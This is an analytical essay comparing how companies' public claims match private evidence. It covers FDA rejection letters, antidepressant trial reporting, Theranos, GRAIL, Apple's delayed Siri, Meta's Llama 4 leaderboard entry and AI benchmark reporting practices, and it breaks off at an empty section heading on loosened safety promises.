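Dated schedules written by Tesla's engineers between 2015 and 2018 would best show whether the company believed its public date for self-driving. If the engineers privately moved their date from 2017 to 2022 soon after pre-sales began, while Musk continued to promise 2017, then Tesla kept a public date it had reason to disbelieve when withdrawing it would have upset paying customers. If the engineers also expected 2017, honest optimism would be the better explanation. Such schedules could become public if the buyers' lawsuit goes to trial.

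Tesla recently stopped selling FSD outright and now offers it only by subscription. Subscribers pay mainly for what the software does now and can cancel if it doesn't improve, so each new sale no longer adds to Tesla's long-term obligations. If pre-selling kept Musk's forecasts so bold, they should become more cautious. His forecast of December 2026 suggests that they haven't, but it may be too soon to tell, because Tesla still has earlier buyers waiting and new Cybercab deposits to protect.

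Separating the effect of selling from those of fundraising and temperament also requires many more companies. Suppose half of all firms that are only raising money let a missed date go uncorrected, and pre-selling raises this to 80%. Researchers would need about 40 firms of each kind for a good chance of detecting the difference, and self-driving has produced one clear pre-seller. They would also need to record forecasts before the outcomes were known. Tesla may soon start taking orders for its humanoid robot, Optimus. Researchers who record Tesla's claims about the robot now, along with those of rivals that aren't taking orders, could make a much clearer comparison than the history of self-driving allows.

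## What drug and diagnostics companies tell regulators and the public

A drug company must show a regulator its trial results before it can sell a drug, and the regulator replies in writing. These records are confidential, but researchers sometimes obtain them and can then check whether the company told investors and doctors less than it knew.

### Rejection letters and press releases

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. The agency long treated these letters as confidential, so the public usually learned only what the company put in a press release. Lurie and colleagues had access to the letters because they worked at the FDA. For *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), they divided each of 61 letters sent between August 2008 and June 2013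 into separate statements and looked for matching statements in the company's press releases.

| What the FDA told companies | How often it did so | How often a press release disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Any reason for refusal | 687 statements | 93 (14%) |
| A problem with efficacy | 191 statements | 30 (16%) |
| A problem with safety | 150 statements | 22 (15%) |
| A new trial is needed | 32 letters | 19 (59%) |
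| More deaths among treated patients | 7 letters | 1 (14%) |

Companies issued no press release about 11 of the FDA's 61 rejection letters, and the releases about another 13 matched nothing in the letters. Someone relying on press releases would therefore have learned none of the FDA's reasons for 24 of the rejections.

Companies were much more open about having to run another trial. Clinical Informatics News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015) suggests that disclosing this makes a rejection sound better, because the company can say it has a clear path forward. A new trial is also hard to hide from investors, who have to pay for it. The extra deaths were easier to leave out. Some may have been due to chance, but a company that thought so could have reported them and explained its reasoning.

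*Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, by two lawyers (Karst and Torrente, 2015), objects that the study didn't say how many of the 687 reasons were material, meaning important enough to matter to investors. It also calls the FDA "hardly unbiased", since the agency wanted the power to publish the letters. Both points are fair, but the study's figures partly answer the first. If companies had mostly left out trivia, they would have disclosed safety and efficacy problems far more often than everything else, but they disclosed 15% of those problems and 12% of the rest.

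Investors who read legal filings learned slightly more than those who read only press releases. Companies mentioned 33 letters in both a press release and a filing with the US securities regulator, and for seven of them they disclosed more of the letter's content in the filing.

The FDA can also refuse to review an application that is too incomplete. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) found in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* that applicants disclosed 16 of 103 such refusals and 5% of the reasons for them. Some applicants may have been private firms with no shareholders to inform.

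All of these applicants were still waiting for approval, and US law restricts promoting a drug at that stage. They had investors to reassure but no customers for the use they wanted approved. Firms evidently withhold bad news even before they have anything to sell, so sales aren't needed to explain why they do it.

### What the published letters have shown

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 past rejection letters. That September it added 89 for drugs it had not approved and promised to release new ones promptly. But Fierce Biotech reports that the FDA stopped in April 2026, after an unnamed drug company objected, and resumed in July. *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported another apparent pause on November 12, but the agency has since posted two letters it sent later that month.

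On December 31, 2025, Corcept Therapeutics announced that the FDA had rejected relacorilant, its drug for Cushing's syndrome, a hormonal disease. Its chief executive, Joseph Belanoff, said the company was "surprised and disappointed". The FDA's rejection letter, which came out a month later, showed that the agency had told Corcept, before the company applied for approval, to "expect significant review issues", according to Fierce Biotech's *Corcept submitted lead asset for approval despite FDA flagging risk*.

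The letter also differed from Corcept's account of the evidence. Corcept had said the FDA acknowledged that one trial met its main goal and that a second "provided confirmatory evidence". The FDA agreed that the first trial had met its goal, but thought the result probably overstated the benefit because only 45% of enrolled patients had reached the part that compared the drug with a placebo. The second trial had missed its main goal, and the FDA considered Corcept's later analysis of some of that trial's patients unreliable.

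Corcept's shares fell by more than 10% on the day the letter became public, according to BioSpace's *FDA Warned Corcept of ‘Significant Review Issues’ for Rejected Drug*. Investors had known about the rejection for a month, so the fall suggests that they learned something important from the letter that the company had not told them.

Companies may now be more open because they expect the FDA to publish rejection letters. Disc Medicine released its own letter when it announced the decision in February 2026. In November, Summit Therapeutics, while still arguing its case, told investors that the FDA wanted proof that its lung cancer drug helps patients live longer. It added that no approved treatment for these patients had shown this. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, took that statement as a hint that the agency had raised its standards.

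Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, said in BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* that companies seem to be giving more detail, but that she had not seen a formal study. Researchers could now do one by repeating Lurie's count for letters sent before and after September 2025. They still wouldn't see the text the FDA blacks out or the minutes of its meetings with companies, which remain private.

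### Antidepressant trials that doctors didn't see

Doctors learn about drugs largely from medical journals. In 2008, Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs for the FDA, and his colleagues compared journal articles on 12 antidepressants with the agency's files. The files covered 74 trials with about 12,500 patients and included the FDA's verdict on each trial, based on the measure of success the company had chosen beforehand.

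| FDA's verdict | Published with the same verdict | Published as positive despite the FDA's verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) were reported as positive, but the FDA judged 51% of the trials in its files to be positive. The published reports included 11 trials presented as positive that the FDA had not judged positive. These reports generally departed from the planned analysis, for example by emphasising a different measure.

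The drugs still worked on average, but less well than the journals suggested. The average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations (a measure of how much patients differ from one another) in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. This means the average patient on the drug did better than 66% of placebo patients according to the journals, and 62% according to the files.

Turner and his colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them. But rejection by journals can't explain why other negative trials were published as positive.

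Companies ran these trials to get their drugs approved, but many of the results had still not been published in journals long after the drugs went on sale. Annual sales were in the billions of dollars (Ioannidis 2008, *Effectiveness of antidepressants*). The study is therefore better evidence than the rejection letters of what firms tell the people who choose their products. It can't show whether selling made the firms less open, because it doesn't compare their conduct before and after approval.

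Reporting of antidepressant trials later improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported seven of the 15 negative trials, compared with about a tenth of the negative trials of older antidepressants. They exaggerated the average benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10 for the older drugs. Companies now had to register trials publicly in advance, which made missing results easier to notice. This is a more likely explanation for the improvement than a weaker sales incentive, because the makers of the newer drugs also had sales to gain. But four drugs of one type are a small sample.

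### Trials that companies pay for

A 2017 review by the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that reviews medical evidence, examined company-funded research across medicine. It combined 75 studies of more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-funded trials were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that a treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 other trials reported that a treatment worked, about 64 of every 100 company-funded trials would. The review found no clear difference in how often the two groups reported favourable results on harms.

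This isn't necessarily dishonest. A company has good reason to pay for large trials only when a drug looks promising. It can also choose an easy comparison, such as a rival drug at a low dose, and report the result accurately. The reviewers found that company-funded trials were no worse on standard measures of quality, so a reader probably couldn't detect the bias by looking for poor methods. More suspiciously, the conclusions of company-funded trials matched their results less often.

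*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of the trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor, as did 80% of those with mixed funding. Much-cited trials are more likely to be successes, which would raise both figures. Neither this study nor the Cochrane review separates drugs already on sale from those awaiting approval, so they show the effect of who funds a trial but not the effect of having customers.

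### Theranos before and after Walgreens

Timing is easier to study at two blood-testing companies, because both sold tests without first having to prove to the FDA that the tests worked. The agency had long chosen not to review most tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself.

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and claimed that it could run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. In 2010 the company agreed to offer its service in stores run by Walgreens, an American pharmacy chain, which eventually put $140 million into the partnership. While seeking the deal, Holmes gave Walgreens reports that praised the technology and carried the logos of two drug companies, Pfizer and Schering-Plough. She later admitted in court that she had added the logos herself. A Pfizer scientist had advised against working with Theranos.

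Walgreens was well placed to check Theranos's claims. In *Bad Blood* (2018), the journalist John Carreyrou describes how the chain hired a laboratory expert, Kevin Hunter, and how Theranos refused his request to see its laboratory. Walgreens went ahead with the deal anyway, partly because it feared losing it to its rival CVS. Competition may make even a large customer reluctant to insist on proof.

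Theranos opened its first Walgreens site in September 2013. Its own device never ran more than 12 kinds of test for patients, and the company ran its other tests on other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had altered to handle tiny samples. The US securities regulator later said that Theranos had told investors it would take in more than $100 million in 2014, but that its revenue that year was little more than $100,000.

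Theranos was making false claims before it had any patients, and there is no clear sign that it exaggerated more after the launch. But its claims could now do more harm, because people were making medical decisions based on its results. Some doctors noticed odd readings, but the public found out only in October 2015, when Carreyrou published the accounts of former employees and others in the *Wall Street Journal*. The following year, Theranos voided two years of results from its device. Customers had not exposed the problem quickly, even though they had their results, because few people take the same blood test at two laboratories.

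### GRAIL before and after its trial

GRAIL's blood test, Galleri, looks for signs of more than 50 types of cancer. In March 2021 the company's scientists published a model of what such a test could achieve. It predicted 78% fewer late-stage diagnoses among people whose cancers the test caught, and 26% fewer cancer deaths overall. GRAIL began selling Galleri in the United States that June for $949. A large trial with England's National Health Service (NHS) started a few months later, and GRAIL had been selling the test for more than four years by the time the result was known.

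Half of the trial's roughly 142,000 participants had Galleri tests each year in addition to normal care. Its main measure was the number of cancers diagnosed at stage III or IV, when they have usually spread. Counting the cancers found would have been easier but less informative. Suppose 1,000 people in each group would normally have a late-stage diagnosis, and the test finds 300 extra cancers early. If those cancers were about to spread, the tested group would have 700 late-stage diagnoses. If they were growing too slowly to matter, it would still have 1,000, and the test would have given 300 people a frightening diagnosis for no benefit.

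*Grail multicancer early detection test* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that adding Galleri didn't significantly reduce late-stage diagnoses across the 12 cancer types that the trial's designers had chosen in advance. An editorial published with the full results in September 2026 concluded that the test wasn't ready for population-wide screening. Galleri may still have some benefit, but the result gives little support for the large benefit that GRAIL's scientists had predicted.

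GRAIL disclosed the missed goal in February 2026, but led its announcement with better news, including fewer diagnoses at stage IV, the most advanced stage. That reduction could matter a great deal to patients, but it is a narrower claim than the one the trial was designed to test, and GRAIL emphasized it after seeing the data. In October, GRAIL still described its mission as "to detect cancer early when it can be cured", much as it had at launch. It could keep that wording after the result because a mission can't be scored like a forecast.

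Harpal Kumar, GRAIL's president, told the Israeli newspaper Globes that he remained convinced the results pointed to the future of early diagnosis (וינרב, 2026, *בדיקת דם אחת הבטיחה מהפכה. ניסוי ענק עדיין מעורר מחלוקת*). According to the same interview, some people outside the company also thought the trial had gone well.

### Did the companies believe their own claims?

GRAIL may have sincerely believed its claims about Galleri. When it launched Galleri, nobody knew how the trial would turn out, and the company took part even though the results could publicly prove it wrong. A company that secretly expected to fail would have been less likely to do that, although GRAIL also needed the trial to persuade the NHS to buy Galleri.

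The drug companies in Lurie's study can't use the same defence, because the FDA had already told them in writing what was wrong. They may have honestly thought the agency was mistaken, but a company that believes in its drug can still report that more of the treated patients died and explain why this doesn't matter. Sincere optimism is therefore a much better explanation for interpreting evidence favourably than for leaving it out.

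Corcept's case is harder to judge because Belanoff may have heard the FDA's warnings, thought them too cautious and been truly surprised by the rejection. Even so, investors who read only his statement would have been misled about how likely the rejection had been.

Under American law, too, it is difficult to separate belief from deceit. In January 2026, two former heads of Spero Therapeutics agreed to pay penalties of $112,500 and $75,000, according to Fierce Biotech's *Former Spero execs fined by SEC over antibiotic efficacy claims*. The SEC said they had kept telling investors that an antibiotic had met its goal in a trial after the FDA had told them otherwise. They neither admitted nor denied this. The law firm Cooley (2026) explains that the SEC accused them only of negligence, which doesn't require an intention to mislead. Spero's shareholders had to show such an intention, or something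 close to it, and a court dismissed their case in 2024 because they hadn't. The court also held that Spero had no general duty to disclose the FDA's interim comments.

Theranos added another company's logo to a report, which could hardly have been an honest mistake. In January 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients. A second jury later convicted the company's president, Ramesh Balwani, of defrauding both groups.

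### How far software resembles medicine

Software companies may disclose even less than the 14% found in medicine, because they are less likely to be caught withholding information. Medical regulators see the whole file, including the failures, but most software has no regulator. Drug companies must also say in advance what will count as success, whereas software developers can usually run several tests and then decide which results to publish, as antidepressant makers once did.

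Customers can judge much software for themselves. A programmer soon finds out if a coding tool doesn't work. Drugs are harder to judge, because someone who recovers from depression can't tell whether the pill was responsible. Companies should therefore find it harder to keep exaggerating the everyday performance of software than the effects of drugs, though this doesn't apply to claims about rare failures.

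Drugs also stay the same after approval, so a trial of a pill remains relevant for decades. But a developer may replace its software before outside testers have finished testing it. The developer can then say that any faults they found no longer apply, and the testers have to start again.

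## AI companies' capability claims against outside measurements

Outsiders can test some claims about AI much sooner than doctors can test claims about a drug. Anyone with the right program can check a computer-readable mathematical proof, but nobody can try a feature that a company has only promised. If the risk of being caught keeps companies accurate, we would expect them to exaggerate most about promised features and least about proofs.

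### Apple's delayed Siri

In June 2024 Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that included a new version of its voice assistant, Siri, which would understand what was on the screen, use personal information stored on the device and carry out tasks across several apps. Among iPhones, only the iPhone 15 Pro models and the coming iPhone 16 range could run these features, so most owners would have to buy a new phone. *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a MacRumors report that Apple advertised the new Siri when the iPhone 16 went on sale in September 2024. Apple pulled the advertisements after it delayed the features in March 2025.

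This was partly a pre-sale, because customers paid for a working phone and for software that didn't yet exist. They waited much longer for some features than for others.

| Feature | When it reached the iPhone 16 | Wait after the phone's launch |
|---|---|---|
| First Apple Intelligence features | October 28, 2024 | 1 month |
| Image tools and a link to ChatGPT | December 11, 2024 | 3 months |
| Priority notifications | March 31, 2025 | 6 months |
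| Siri with personal context and screen awareness | September 14, 2026 | 24 months |

The first three dates come from a decision by the National Advertising Division (2025), the American advertising industry's review body, which opened an inquiry without waiting for a complaint. The last date comes from Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026). Even then, Apple labelled the new Siri a "beta", according to MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026). In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blames European competition rules for keeping it off iPhones in the EU.

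Apple's website had listed all these features, including the new Siri, under the words "Available Now". A footnote led to a small notice at the bottom of the page, which said some features would arrive "in software updates in the coming months". The National Advertising Division found that the notice was too easy to miss and contradicted the headline. Apple pointed to its press releases and a support page, but the claims did not link to them. During the inquiry, Apple put a bold notice under each Siri claim saying the feature was still in development. It also permanently withdrew a commercial showing the new Siri at work, so the division never ruled on whether the demonstration was accurate. In a reply published by BBB National Programs, which runs the division, Apple said it disagreed with the findings on features that had since become available but would follow the recommendations.

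Any iPhone 16 owner could disprove the "Available Now" claim on Apple's website by asking Siri to do one of the advertised tasks. The site's other claim, "in the coming months", was a forecast and much harder to check. Yet "Available Now" stayed up for months, and Apple deleted it only after the review, according to heise online's *After report by consumer advocates*. Owners could check the claim only after they had bought the phone, and many probably assumed that the next update would add what was missing.

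Apple's customers had more success in court than Tesla's. By April 2025 they had brought three potential class actions in California and Canada. In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle a false advertising claim, and a judge approved the deal in July (Miller, 2026, *Apple Siri settlement*). Owners can claim up to $95 per device (Revell, 2026, *Apple settlement could mean a payout for some iPhone owners*). Tsai, a software developer, thought the more likely payout of $25 was little consolation to someone who had spent more than $800 on a phone for features that never came.

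A payment that small may not deter a company. Suppose Apple makes a profit of $300 on each phone and later pays every buyer $25. Apple still profits from the advertising if more than one in 12 buyers would have kept an old phone without it. Damage to Apple's reputation would raise the cost, but nobody has measured that damage.

Apple may have sincerely expected to deliver the new Siri within months, unlike the firms that regulators have accused of selling AI they didn't have. It gave up its planned release date about six months after the phone went on sale, whereas Tesla has renewed its promise of full self-driving for a decade. When Apple (2026) introduced the finished version in June, it again advertised personal context and screen awareness, and the assistant could answer complex questions in Engadget's early tests. The features Apple had originally promised were therefore possible, but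 its timing was off by two years. However, Apple used Google's Gemini models to train the software behind the new Siri, so its own technology may have been further from ready than Apple implied in its 2024 commercial.

### The version of Llama 4 that nobody could download

A company launching an AI model can describe a product that already exists, and outsiders can usually try it the same day. Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 and advertised the LMArena score of one of them, Maverick. LMArena is a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into chess-style ratings, so a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

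Meta reported an LMArena rating of 1417 for Maverick, which put it in second place. But the company had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version it was releasing. The released version came 32nd when LMArena tested it about a week later. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, so the claim was literally true. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

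Outsiders noticed the problem within days because they could download Maverick and compare its answers with those on the site. That was far quicker than the two years Apple's customers waited for Siri. Meta advertised the better score even though somebody was almost certain to compare the two versions. Most people who saw the launch claim probably never saw the correction, which may be why the company wasn't deterred.

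Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that LMArena's rules had favoured large companies more generally. Developers could test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before launching Llama 4. The paper's co-authors include Sayash Kapoor, a critic of industry forecasts, and researchers who worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies criticised in the paper.

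Publishing only the best of many results raises a score even if the versions are all equally good. Suppose 27 versions each have a true rating of 1400, but each measured rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points because the number of votes is limited. The best of the 27 will score about 1420 on average. A rival's single, equally good model will average 1400 and appear worse. New votes would gradually remove the extra 20 points, but by then people will have seen the higher score in the launch announcement.

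Choosing the best of several versions is ordinary product development. If Meta had picked a truly better version and released it, customers would have benefited. The practice is misleading when the chosen version scored best by luck or when the company releases a different one.

### How a true score can mislead

Developers have to choose how to word the questions, which tools the model may use and which rival models to compare it with. Each choice can make a model look more capable, even if every published number is accurate.

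*One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) measured how prompt wording affects the scores of six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can search or sort it by meaning. These models take a prompt, a short instruction that describes the task, and leaderboards usually report one score from one prompt. The researchers had language models write about 40 reasonable prompts for each of 11 datasets, ran every model with every prompt, and compared the spread of scores with the published score.

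Most of the models had published scores above the median for these prompts. The model bge-large would have risen from fifth place to third if it had been tested with its best prompts while the others kept their usual ones. Someone who controlled every model's prompts could put any of the six in first place by giving it the best prompts and the others the worst. That result is an upper limit, since developers on a public leaderboard control only their own prompts.

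A published score above the median isn't necessarily exaggerated. Developers know their models well and may recommend a prompt that works better than most, and a customer who uses it would get the advertised performance. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen also found published scores that were too low, sometimes drastically. They stress that a developer may report the score from whichever prompt worked best during development, without trying to game the test. All six models they tested were small, so the effect could be larger or smaller in the systems that companies sell.

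The set-up around a model can affect its score even more. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which a player must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments by acting in them. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, in a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% in the standard set-up, according to a statement by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

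OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on a test adapted for it and about 70% in the standard set-up. Both scores are correct, but they support different claims. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard set-up, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. A reader who compares 100% with 79% will think OpenAI is 21 points ahead, when under equal conditions it was about nine points behind. The adapted score may still be more useful to a customer who will use Astra with software built for it. Comparing the companies on that basis would require adapting the test just as carefully for Claude.

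ARC Prize verified the 100% run and stated the difference in set-up, so readers could discount the score accordingly. OpenAI could still emphasise the better number, but the outside check limited how misleading that could be. Leading models scored below 1% when ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, so even the lower figure is a very large improvement in eight months, more than twice the gap between the two set-ups' scores.

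Developers also choose the scores they print beside their own. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers had rerun the rival models under one set-up in only eight of the reports, and in 22 they had copied some or all of their rivals' scores from elsewhere. Copying is sometimes unavoidable, because a company can't always get access to a rival's model. But suppose a developer spends a month finding settings that raise its own model's score from 70% to 75%, then prints a rival's old score of 72%, which the same effort would have raised to 77%. The developer's model will appear to lead by three points, though it would trail by two if both models had been tuned.

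Even a fair comparison can mislead when the difference is tiny. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) examined saved answers to mathematics competition questions from models that got at least 95% right. It identified pairs of models separated by one correct answer out of 180, then checked a second batch of answers to the same questions. The order reversed in eight of 32 comparisons. A company could therefore truthfully announce that its model outscored a rival's on such a test, even though the result might reverse if both models were tested again.

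### Developers' scores beside outsiders' scores

These cases show that developers can exaggerate, but not how often they do. To find out, researchers need many pairs of scores on the same tests, with one score in each pair from the developer and the other from an outsider.

Developers and outsiders rarely publish scores for the same model on the same benchmark. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, scores came only from the developer or only from outsiders. The source was usually an outsider, but developers were the only source much more often for benchmarks that test agents (15.1%) than for safety benchmarks (0.8%). Agents are among the main products AI companies now sell, so some of the missing independent scores are ones customers would find especially useful.

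Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported a result on the same metric. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than the study's threshold of 5%. These differences don't show that developers inflate their scores, because some may be between two outside organisations, and a developer's score could be the lower one. The threshold also doesn't account for chance variation.

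Outsiders who get a lower score than a developer reported usually can't tell whether the developer exaggerated or just ran the test differently, because developers rarely publish enough detail. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the researchers checked a database for basic settings, such as the maximum length of an answer and how much randomness the model was allowed. The outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of this information on average, and the developers' contained none, though developers may have published some settings in places the database didn't cover.

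Türkoğlu's sample shows a similar pattern, with only eight of the 40 reports on open-weight models including any test by a third party. These eight partly overlap with the eight that reran rival models. Outsiders can test an open-weight model after its release, so the models in the other reports may have been tested later. But on launch day, when press coverage is heaviest, readers of those reports had only the developer's word. Türkoğlu used language models to read the reports, and no human has yet checked their classifications.

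Lin and Lin have the most promising data. They collected 5,371 scores that developers had published for 354 model versions on 148 benchmarks. For 13 of the benchmarks, they matched 824 scores with measurements of the same models by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. They wanted a better way to combine benchmarks into one ranking, not to measure exaggeration. Adding the outside measurements moved models by about four to six places on average, depending on how the benchmarks were weighted. Part of that movement came from the extra weight the added scores gave those 13 benchmarks.

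The rankings therefore held up fairly well under outside measurement, which is reassuring for a customer who only wants to know which model is better. But stable rankings can't show much about exaggeration, because the order would be the same if every developer's settings added five points to its score. Uniform inflation of this kind is likely when rivals push each other into exaggerating by the same amount.

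Developers have a lot of room to choose which tests to report. In the same collection, they published scores on an average of only 15 of the 148 benchmarks. Much of this is innocent, since some tests are newer than some models and others cover skills a model was never meant to have. To test the effect of selective reporting, Lin and Lin hid three-quarters of a nearly complete set of scores from an older benchmark. When they hid scores at random, a ranking based on the rest had a correlation of 0.17 with results it hadn't used. When they kept mostly high scores, the correlation fell to 0.11. It also fell when they kept mostly low ones, so selective reporting of either kind makes models harder to compare.

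### Developers with nothing to sell

Researchers who have no customers still want citations, funding and a high place on the leaderboard. Türkoğlu cites a study in which Narang and colleagues retested many proposed improvements to the transformer, the design behind most language models, in one shared set-up and found that most didn't help. The proposals came mainly from research papers rather than product launches, so claims can fail on retesting even without a sales incentive. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen compare choosing a favourable prompt to "p-hacking", in which scientists try several analyses and report the one that worked.

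Some evidence hints that developers with nothing to sell exaggerate less. The models whose published scores Kostiuk and Enevoldsen found clearly too low were the bge models, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit institute. A different prompt would have raised those scores. The researchers' main example of a score that was too high came from Qwen3, made by Alibaba, which sells access to its models. But the bge models are older, and their developers may have had less reason to think about prompts. The study also covered only six models, so two or three different choices could have reversed the pattern.

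Türkoğlu's sample of 40 reports also hints that developers report more carefully when they aren't selling the model. OLMoE, a model led by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, was one of three that did best on his five measures of good reporting, while 24 of the reports met none of them. Its developers tested each of their four claims about its design by training the model with and without the relevant feature. They also ran all the evaluations themselves instead of copying rivals' scores. The other two, X-MOD and ELECTRA, came from research groups that included staff of Meta and Google. Those companies had products to sell, but they published these models as research rather than as products.

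A model's purpose may therefore matter more than whether its developer has customers. Scientists expect their peers to ask which change improved the results, whereas customers mostly want to know whether the finished model works. This is a guess, because neither study sorted developers by what they had to sell. An easy check would be to have someone who doesn't know the results label each model as a product or a research release.

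### Mathematics that a computer can check

Developers have much less room to choose a favourable set-up when they claim a mathematical proof. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it said solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, came with code in Lean, a programming language for proofs, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean's checker accepts a proof only if each line follows from the axioms and from results already proved, so persuasive writing can't hide a missing step.

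OpenAI's claim was much bolder than a gain of a few points on a benchmark, and it has mostly held up. A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them (0.4%) because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The proof checker Lean would catch such an error anywhere except in the theorem statement. People have to read the roughly 400 manuscripts without code to find any mistakes, which takes much longer.

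OpenAI also selected its results, but selection does less harm here because a correct proof stays correct however many other attempts failed. By contrast, publishing only the best 372 scores from 4,000 runs of a benchmark would exaggerate what a model can do. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. The 372 it solved or advanced are therefore about 9% of the total. Without the number of attempts, those successes would give far too flattering an impression of how often the model succeeds.

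The proof checker Lean confirms that the code proves the formal statement, but a person has to confirm that this statement means the same as the famous problem in the company's announcement. Lean also can't determine whether "progress" on a problem is large or trivial, or whether another mathematician had the main idea first. A company that wanted to exaggerate would probably do so in the press release rather than in the proofs.

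OpenAI's accuracy here has at least two possible explanations. The company may have been careful because mathematicians would quickly expose mistakes, which would fit the view that the risk of discovery restrains firms. Or it may have used proof checkers to find its own honest errors before publishing. In that case, checking would have improved its claims even if it never wished to exaggerate, and the manuscripts are weak evidence about its incentives. A company can also choose to make its boldest claims in the field where its technology is strongest.

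Few customers buy an AI model to prove theorems, so OpenAI's sales incentive was also less direct than Apple's. It still gains if people conclude from the proofs that its products will be good at everything else. The proofs can't show that, and an office manager choosing software would learn more from trying it for a week.

### A way to test whether checking restrains developers

The cases above differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of outside checking on companies' claims. Apple was selling phones with unfinished software, Meta was giving a model away, and OpenAI was publishing mathematics. A better test would hold the developer and the model constant and vary only the chance that an overstated claim would be discovered.

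An independent testing body could ask companies to submit their scores on a large set of benchmarks before each launch. It would announce in advance that it would rerun a randomly chosen half of the benchmarks and publish the results beside the company's own, then secretly rerun the other half. If companies exaggerate less when they expect a check, their scores should exceed the outside results by less on the announced half.

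The experiment could be small. Suppose developers' scores are on average four points too high when they expect no check and one point too high when they expect one, and the gaps have a standard deviation of six points. About 63 scores in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or somewhat more if scores for the same model tend to have similar errors. The secret reruns would work only once or twice, because companies would soon learn to expect them.

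Researchers can start with a rougher comparison, using the 824 pairs of scores that Lin and Lin have already matched. After excluding tests run under clearly different conditions, they could subtract Artificial Analysis's score from the developer's in each pair and average the differences. They could then check whether the gap is wider for models on sale than for research releases, and whether it widened after each company's first paid launch. If research releases show the same gap as products, the cause is more likely the ordinary wish to look good than the need to sell.

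## How AI companies' safety claims have changed

Companies have more freedom in their safety claims than in their capability claims, because outsiders can rerun a benchmark but have no such test for a warning that AI might cause a catastrophe or a promise to handle it responsibly. People disagree about how a company will use that freedom once it has customers. Some expect it to play down the danger because buyers want safe products. Others expect it to emphasize the danger, because people who hear that a model could hack a bank will probably assume it can also do ordinary office work.

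In the same week, a company could warn about the model it is developing and reassure customers about the one it sells. Warnings are also easy to issue, whereas keeping a promise to stop training a dangerous model could cost billions. A company guided by its sales incentive would probably keep issuing warnings as long as they impress people, and loosen its promises once they interfere with sales.

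### Warnings before and after there were customers

In February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Some of his later statements were much milder. ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees*, a list of AI companies' shifting positions, pairs his remark that AI going wrong could mean "lights out for all of us" with a later one that AGI will "change the world much less than we think". But Altman made the "lights out" remark in January 2023, more than two years after OpenAI began selling access to its models, so this change didn't coincide with the company's first sale. ControlAI campaigns for stricter AI laws and was looking for inconsistencies, so its list leaves out executives whose views stayed the same.

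Having customers doesn't seem to push every company's warnings in the same direction. Leaders of larger technology companies have mostly dismissed the danger. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Both companies had plenty of AI products to sell, so we would expect them to have tried frightening people if that were an easy way to win customers. Anthropic, by contrast, has continued to warn of catastrophe as its sales have grown.

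### Promises that companies have loosened

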